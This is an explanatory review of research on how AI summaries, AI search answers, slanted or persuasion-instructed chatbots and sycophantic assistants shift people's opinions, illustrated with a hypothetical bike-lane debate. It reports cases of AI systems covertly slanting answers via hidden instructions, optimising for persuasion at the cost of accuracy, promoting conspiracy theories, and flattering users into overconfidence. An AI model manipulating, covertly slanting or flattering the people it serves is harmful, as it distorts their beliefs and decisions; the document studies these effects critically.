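Suppose the council publishes ten points about Ana's bike lane. Six are in favour: fewer injuries, a safer route to school, faster cycling, cleaner air, less noise and a grant that covers most of the cost. Four are against: lost parking, slower buses, harder deliveries and a risk to local shops. An AI tool cuts the list to three points, which it can do in 120 ways:

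| Points in the summary | Possible summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 20 | 17% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 60 | 50% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 36 | 30% |
| 0 for, 3 against | 4 | 3% |

Sixty per cent of the council's points favour the lane. A three-point summary can't match that share exactly. The closest has two points for the lane and one against (67%). If the tool chose its three points at random, a third of its summaries would have more points against the lane than for it.

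A summary with the right ratio of points for and against can still skew readers' opinions, because some points matter more than others. For example, "less noise, faster cycling, lost parking" and "fewer injuries, a safer route to school, harder deliveries" both list two points for a bike lane and one against, but the first would probably leave most readers less enthusiastic about the lane.

The order and wording of the three points can also affect readers' opinions. People often give extra weight to whatever they read first. They may respond differently to "two of the 40 shops lost customers" than to "38 of the 40 shops lost no customers", though both describe the same result. A short summary has little room for qualifications. Suppose the council reports that injuries on a similar street fell by a third, from nine to six. A summary that keeps "fell by a third" but drops the numbers is accurate,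 but it makes the evidence sound much stronger.

Real tools favour some kinds of content over others. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews favour themes that many reviews share. Fake reviews resemble each other more than genuine ones do, so they create more of these themes and get too much weight. Similarly, if 50 residents paste an identical complaint about parking into a council consultation, a tool might treat parking as the main issue.

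In another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching report that after Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated their reviews improved their sales rank more than their competitors. This fits their argument, but Amazon didn't assign the summaries at random, so something else about those sellers may have helped them.

### How often a summary changes the tone

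*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their source. On average, the models tested did so in 26.42% of cases. The summaries gave extra weight to the beginning of the source in 10.12% of cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Any difference between the two labels counted as a change.

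Most of the changes were to or from neutral. GPT-3.5, for example, changed the label of 16% of the Amazon reviews, but switched it between positive and negative in only 1.6% of cases. Its most common change was from positive to neutral, at 7.4%.

Some of these changes may be improvements. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and wallpaper, then complained about its storage and battery and said they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. "Negative" seems a reasonable description of the customer's opinion, since they were returning the tablet.

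To test whether such changes affect decisions, the team recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

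The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary summary. The most common change to Amazon reviews in the earlier version of the paper would presumably have made people slightly less keen to buy. Participants also only said what they would do, without spending any money.

### Reading the summary first

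Shoppers can usually read both the summary and the reviews, so the reviews might correct a misleading summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 US adults and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on five-point scales after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the summary or the reviews first.

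They also made a positive and a negative version of each summary by rewriting Amazon's own, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in its direction. Their regression gives these estimates for someone with an average rating beforehand:

| Shift towards the AI summary, in points | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
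|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The negative summaries may have had more influence partly because the seller's description had already given people a good impression, leaving less room for ratings to rise. The effect of order is harder to dismiss, because customer reviews had about as much influence in either position, while the summary had much more when people read it first, which is where many websites put it.

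When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews, so reading them did help. In about half of all cases, the summary didn't change people's rating at all.

Participants also said they found the reviews more helpful, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate how much the summaries influence them. They may be right, but someone can find the reviews more useful without underestimating how much a summary changed their rating. Participants also answered the same questions three times for each product, which makes it more likely that they changed their ratings because they thought they were expected to. The experiment did not measure whether the ratings lasted beyond the session.

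A summary can mislead people without taking a side. Wang and colleagues cite research by Govers and others in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. The sentence "Some residents support the lane and others object" is true whether a street is split 50 to 50 or 90 to 10.

### From a ranked list to one answer

Researchers were studying slanted search results long before search engines wrote their own answers. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had undecided people research election candidates on a mock search engine. Every participant could find the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate or the other. People tended to move towards the candidate whose pages ranked higher, a result the researchers called the search engine manipulation effect.

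A replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, notes that the shift in voting preferences reached 80% in some demographic groups. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 50 to 90 supporters among 100 people would be an 80% shift.

In one of the 2015 experiments, with over 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and their opinions shifted even further than the others' did. The replication suggests that people may trust computer output too much. Those who noticed the bias may also simply have paid the most attention to the top results.

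In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied direct answers, shown in a box above the search results or spoken by a voice assistant. In three experiments, 1,736 Americans considered two candidates for prime minister of Australia. The researchers chose a foreign election so that participants would be undecided. This makes shifts in opinion easy to detect, but probably larger than they would be among people voting in their own country.

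A slanted search ranking influences which pages people open, but they still read what each author wrote and may notice that the authors disagree. When an AI tool combines several pages into one answer, it selects which sources to rely on, resolves their disagreements and leaves out some points before anyone reads it. People can also get the answer without opening any pages, so they are less likely to come across the missing points by accident.

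Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of adding such an answer to an otherwise balanced page. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. These were the effects compared with pages that had no summary, all in the direction of the slant:

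| Effect size (d) | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

When the researchers compared the two kinds of summary directly, the difference in their effects on what people planned to do could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't show that only warnings change people's plans.

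The effect on attitudes is about as large as the shift Jakesch and colleagues found in survey answers after people wrote with a slanted assistant, although here people only had to read. Everything in the summary was also in the search results, and people spent about as long on the page with or without it. Their attitudes therefore seem to have changed because of which points the summary selected, rather than because they had more facts. But many people probably didn't read all twelve results, so some of the summary would have been new to them.

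Placing the summary at the top instead of in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. Xu and colleagues asked about knowledge and trust only after people had seen the page, so the summary could have influenced those answers.

Participants couldn't click on the results or type their own query, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Half of them finished the study in under five minutes. Someone who searches for several days might forget a single summary, or might see the same slant many times. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts.

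### One-sided questions

Searchers can also introduce a slant through the wording of their questions. If Ana asked an AI search tool "Why will the bike lane ruin parking?" instead of "What are the arguments about the bike lane?", an accurate answer would be one-sided.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether conversational search encourages such questions. They randomly assigned 115 people to use ordinary search, a GPT-4 chatbot, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents about universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities (places that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement). Participants had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

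For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing opinion from the share that favoured it. The average was 1.5% with ordinary search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that showed its sources. Since people made only three or four queries each, the gap between ordinary search and either chatbot is about half a query per person.

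Part of this difference may come from how people phrase their queries. A search for "student loan forgiveness" doesn't reveal the person's opinion, whereas one chatbot user wrote, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." People using ordinary search could also choose which results to read, and they opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't.

Chatbot users' attitudes changed no more than those of people who used ordinary search, and their essays were no more one-sided. But with only 37 to 40 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.65 or more, so it can't rule out a shift of the size Xu and colleagues found. When participants read two new articles, one on each side, however, chatbot users agreed more strongly with the one on their own side, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with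 0.8 points for search users.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot towards or against each person's existing opinion. These were the averages for each group:

| | Chatbot agrees | Neutral | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Attitude shift towards own side (points) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

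A chatbot that disagreed with people made their essays more balanced but hardly changed their questions or attitudes. A chatbot that agreed with them led to far more one-sided questions, and its effect on attitudes compared with the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers reused the neutral group from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between that group and the other two.

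We can learn more from later experiments about how answers affect people than about how people ask questions. Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues chose what participants would read, which isolates the influence of a summary but prevents people from seeking out their own side. There is some evidence that what people read affects what they ask next. *The Power of Framing* (Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger, 2025) found that the framing of news headlines changed people's follow-up searches, although the effect was modest and faded over time. The study did not test AI answers.

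### How often readers open the sources

Links to sources could help readers find the points and qualifications that an answer leaves out, but only if readers open them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports 2025 data on real Google searches. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely opened the sources cited in the overview.

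These figures don't prove that AI Overviews halve clicks, because Google may show the overviews more often for questions that a short answer can settle. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting a randomised experiment at The Washington Post. The experiment included 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search over 38 days in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer above it with links to up to five articles.

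The AI answer reduced the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result by 21 percentage points. Readers opened an article cited in the answer after about 14% of searches, so the net drop in clicks on articles was about seven points. However, people searched 29% more often, and each reader read slightly more articles overall.

Readers opened cited articles much more often on the newspaper's website than on Google, perhaps because people who search there usually want to read its articles. Even so, most searches did not lead readers to open a cited article. Many readers who see a slanted answer will therefore never check it against its sources.

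### Wrong answers and slanted answers

In a study published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news for mistakes and poor sources. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

Audits of Google's AI Overviews have produced more mixed findings. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries between March and April 2026. The websites cited in the overviews were more credible than the search results on the same page, but nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear among those results. Someone who scrolled down to check an answer could therefore miss some of its sources.

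*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that, for political queries, about 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility ratings, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search and 15.0% for Google's Gemini chatbot. The difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search is small, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

None of these audits measured anyone's opinion. If an AI answer gives the wrong date for the council's vote on the bike lane, Ana might miss the meeting without changing her mind about the lane. An answer with three accurate points against the lane would pass a fact-check but might change her mind. An answer can also be both inaccurate and selective. After their experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues had to correct factual errors in some participants' pages, so it was not purely a test of selecting true statements.

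### Wider reading and corrected beliefs

AI answers could also improve what people read and believe. Lee and colleagues found that Washington Post readers with AI answers encountered a wider range of topics. The "effective number of topics", which accounts for how evenly someone's reading is spread, rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per person. These readers also had more in common, as 55% encountered at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of readers without AI answers.

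These gains depend on people reading the answers, because the researchers counted every answer that appeared on screen as read. When they counted only the articles people opened, the widely read topics reached 35% of readers with AI answers, slightly fewer than without them. How widely each person's reading was spread did not differ significantly.

Lee and colleagues also measured topics, not opinions. An answer that cites articles about immigration, housing and schools covers several topics, but it might favour the same party on all of them. The researchers identified the topics from the cited articles and did not analyse the text of the answers, so they could not tell whether readers saw more sides of an issue.

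Whether an opinion shift is harmful also depends on what people believed before. Public health bodies have long warned against drinking raw milk and recommended fluoridated water. A summary that lists only harms should therefore move readers closer to expert advice on raw milk and further from it on fluoridation. Xu, Dash and colleagues combined these topics in their main analysis and measured whether people saw something as good or bad, wise or foolish. They did not test what people knew, so some of the attitude shifts they recorded could have been corrections.

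## Conversations with chatbots that argue or lean to one side

An AI summary gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot can respond to what someone writes. If Ana says she doesn't own a car, it can stop discussing parking and bring up slower buses instead. In many experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to change people's minds. In others, the chatbot helps with a task while leaning to one side, which is closer to the unrequested influence people might meet in everyday use.

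### Asking a slanted chatbot for help

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested politically slanted chatbots on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. They made these by adding hidden text to the messages people sent to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants knew they would be using AI but not that it might be slanted.

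In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics, and rated their opinion of each on a seven-point scale before and after. One was a topic that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a US law against wildlife trafficking), and the other was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end). People mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

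On topics liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot moved Democrats to the right. Their odds of shifting right by any given amount or more were about 4.2 times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot (a regression coefficient of 1.44). The result for Republicans was almost the same. On topics conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, with odds ratios of 2.3 for Democrats and 2.2 for Republicans.

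The liberal chatbot didn't shift opinions on the liberal topics any further than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in that direction. The neutral chatbot had refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political test, so declining to take sides evidently doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. Learning what the Lacey Act was may have been enough to make people like it more.

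In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided the remaining budget among four services. They submitted a first version, got feedback from the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. These were the average changes when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party:

| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
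|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The figures aren't adjusted for the changes made by people who used the neutral chatbot. Compared with that group, the clear differences were in education and veterans for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans.

Asking people for a second version after feedback encourages them to revise, and 48% of participants asked the chatbot what it would do. Some may have taken its advice on an imaginary city without changing their own views. But people with the neutral chatbot were also asked for a second version, so the direction of the extra changes must have come from the slant.

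Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the chatbots' messages in the budget task. The three versions used broadly similar persuasion techniques (the difference was not quite significant, at p = 0.07) but emphasised different subjects. The conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equality and vulnerable residents. A Democrat who has always respected veterans might give them more money after reading about their sacrifices. That would fit accessibility, since the Democrat's values would not have changed.

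In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 participants to decide whether to alter US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who had a neutral chatbot. Even a chatbot's ordinary summaries of historical events can shift opinions, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026).

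In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice the bias, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. A larger share noticed the bias than in the essay experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, perhaps because Fisher and colleagues asked directly in their final survey whether the model was biased. The higher share may also mean that the slant was heavier than in an ordinary assistant.

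### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Instructing a chatbot to argue makes it easier to study which of its features change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

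The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its position. The researchers then compared versions to see what made the effect larger:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
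| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The first row measures scale, which combines a model's size with the amount of text it was trained on. The estimate is most reliable for open models, because the researchers could give them all the same further training. Among commercial models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, while the much smaller March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness most likely came from changes in post-training, which OpenAI had not published.

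To train for persuasion directly, the researchers built a reward model from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore make a free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one from a year earlier.

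No method of personalisation increased the chatbots' effect on opinions by more than one point. The researchers were testing a common worry, that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. They gave the models participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender, party and other details. But even a chatbot without this information could read whatever the participant typed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having information about someone before the conversation, not the effect of responding to what they say during it.

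Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots persuade people more by conversing with them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, a gap of 2.9 points, but they acknowledge that smaller studies had contradicted this result. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither customised messages nor conversations worked better than one basic argument.

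### More facts, and more mistakes

Giving lots of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. It beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values, and the moral appeals did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all versions of the chatbot, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the researchers could explain.

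The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence probably also makes a chatbot sound more serious and write longer replies, and those changes may account for some of the 0.3 points.

The claims also became less accurate. Another model searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of all claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models had instructions to use facts:

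| Share of claims rated accurate | Other strategies | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

In the most persuasive conversations, the chatbot made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. People in those conversations therefore read roughly six or seven false claims instead of one, and about 15 true ones instead of five. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they remembered, and the true ones were all chosen to support one side.

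The mistakes may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, versions with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

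More persuasive chatbots were not always less accurate. Training open models on successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. Larger open models were also more accurate and more persuasive. So the trade-off seems to come from particular ways of making a chatbot persuasive, and developers might avoid some of it by checking for accuracy.

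### Champions, canvassers and a slower AI

Human persuaders can also use facts, but they type them more slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss political issues by text with either an AI model or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

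| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

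Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what AI would have written instead. Afterward they used about 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

Slowing the AI models down had a much larger effect. They normally replied within a second, with an average of 294 words. When the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' pace and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much.

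This is better evidence that claims matter than the earlier correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slower version. But they limited speed and length, which in turn reduced the number of claims. A person who gets a long reply within a second may also have less energy to argue with it. To separate this effect from that of the claims, the researchers would need equally long replies with fewer facts.

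People were bad at spotting the false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The AI models were also better at changing behaviour. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a control group, people gave 21p more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and 7p more after talking to canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers had to persuade strangers by text, so the result doesn't show how they would have done on a doorstep.

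### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot that supplies many facts can also weaken a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against their particular version. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Their belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

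A fall of 20% would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so most participants still believed the theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, argues that people also still have the needs that drew them to it. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves you hungry. Those needs could lead people back to the theory or to a new one. Participants' belief in unrelated theories also weakened, which is some evidence against this, but two months may be too short to tell.

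*Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same team with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the experiment, and the effect persisted in most of them. Teams with some of the same members have reported similar results for antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and have extended the method to theories about events still unfolding (Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). A replication by an independent team would be a stronger check.

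The same technique can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models could increase belief in these theories as well as reduce it, although large changes were more common when the models argued against a theory. Correcting participants afterwards reversed the increase. Models instructed to provide only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Whether such a conversation corrects or misleads people therefore depends heavily on who writes the model's instructions and how the developer has trained it.

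### How much remains after months

Several teams have followed up with participants to see how much of the change in opinion lasted. In one such study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that US states offer their residents.

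| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Five to ten months | About 14% |

In the last of these studies, the shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after those conversations.

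If 60% of the remaining shift in opinion disappeared every month, almost none would be left after ten months. The follow-ups used different issues and models, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears early and a small part lasts. The lasting part is evidence against a demand effect, because few participants would still be trying to please the experimenters ten months later.

It's not clear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs seemed to last better. A person who learns that a key piece of evidence was false may have no reason to start believing it again, whereas someone with a new opinion on taxes will keep hearing arguments from the other side.

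### Open argument and incidental slant

People who realise that a chatbot is arguing for one side can discount what it writes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning did too. Participants in the study by Fisher and colleagues had less reason to be on guard because they thought they were getting help. But those who recognised the slant shifted about as much as the rest, so awareness may offer less protection when a chatbot is also useful.

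The two kinds of chatbot also give users different information. An AI model instructed to persuade may make dozens of claims in one conversation, and a fact-checker can test them. A slanted assistant can answer each question correctly and still emphasise veterans over schools. But its user asks the questions, and some participants asked for a topic's pros and cons, which gives even a slanted chatbot a reason to mention both sides.

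How long the effect of an incidental slant lasts is unknown, because Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation. A single shift might fade as quickly as the others did, but people return to an assistant. Suppose Ana discusses local politics with a slanted chatbot once a month, each conversation moves her by 5 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next one. Her shift after each conversation would settle at

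5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3 points

and would fall to about 3.3 before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely if the chatbot repeats its arguments. An assistant that also tends to agree with its user might end up strengthening whatever opinion the user brought along.

### When people are free to leave

All these experiments used paid participants, and Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages per task. An ordinary user can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts to lecture, which is a serious objection to applying the results to everyday life.

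In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still get their fee, but they continued for seven on average. Stopping early might not have prevented the influence either. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points. Most of the effect could therefore be achieved with a text no longer than many chatbot answers. But people who have set aside time for a paid study probably read more carefully than someone glancing at an answer on their phone.

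Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to start a conversation. For about $200, they got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second ad offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Even if each of these conversations raised support by about 5 percentage points, the lasting effect found in the survey experiment, average support among everyone who saw the ad would rise by only about 0.04 points.

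The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. This comparison assumes that a video ad would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, while the chatbot would keep 100%. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, video ads would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

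Newer chatbots may be more useful to campaigns. The Claude models that Chen and colleagues tested were no more persuasive than videos of human advocates, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven later models outperformed campaign ads. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments during real election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. They show that chatbots' influence isn't limited to obscure issues, but the researchers recruited the voters and assigned them a chatbot.

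The cost of attracting people matters much less for unrequested influence, so the objection applies more to a campaign's chatbot than to a popular assistant with a slight slant. Nobody has to buy an ad to get Ana to open an assistant she already uses, and she has a reason to read the answer because she asked the question. It is still uncertain how closely ordinary users read the answers and how often they ask about anything political.

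The Meta ads can't settle that, because Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the people who responded changed their minds. The transcripts do suggest that paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the ads. A test under ordinary conditions would have to survey everyone who was offered the chatbot, including those who left after one line.

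## Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. It pushes people further into the view they already hold, whereas a slanted chatbot pulls all its users towards the same side. Suppose Ana rates her support for the bike lane at 40 out of 100 and her neighbour rates his at 60. An assistant slanted against the lane might move them to 35 and 55, while a sycophantic one might move them to 35 and 65.

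In the sycophantic case, the two neighbours' average stays at 50, so an experiment comparing only group averages would find no effect. Researchers therefore also measure extremity, the distance from the middle of the scale, which here rises from 10 to 15 for each neighbour. People can get a similar result from an assistant that isn't sycophantic by asking it one-sided questions, but a sycophantic assistant tends to take their side as soon as they reveal it.

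Slant and sycophancy can also have opposite effects on a person's opinions. The Financial Times' data editor has argued that AI tools tend to steer people towards mainstream and expert opinion, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). If someone believes a conspiracy theory, that slant would weaken the belief, while sycophancy would strengthen it.

### What an assistant's agreement is worth

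Suppose Ana is 60% sure that the lane will hurt local shops, and an assistant agrees with her. How much more confident she should be depends on how likely the assistant was to agree if she was wrong. Her initial odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the assistant is twice as likely to agree when she is right, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) doubles the odds:

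1.5 × 2 = 3, which is a probability of 3/4, or 75%

If the assistant agrees with everyone, it is equally likely to agree whether Ana is right or wrong, so her odds should stay at 1.5, or 60%. But she may wrongly believe that its agreement doubles the odds. If she then asks the same question three times in different words and counts each answer as new evidence, her odds reach 12 and she ends up 92% sure.

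United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical study in which even an ideal reasoner could spiral into a false belief when talking to a sycophantic AI. An ideal reasoner who starts out 60% confident in a belief can stay at 60% only if she knows that the assistant always agrees. If she underestimates how often it agrees, she will become overconfident even though she reasons perfectly from that estimate.

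An assistant can also mislead people with true evidence. In a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule is only that the numbers increase, but many people guess that they go up by two. If someone with that guess asks for more examples and gets 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, both follow the true rule but make the wrong guess seem more likely. An example like 1, 5, 40 would reveal the mistake.

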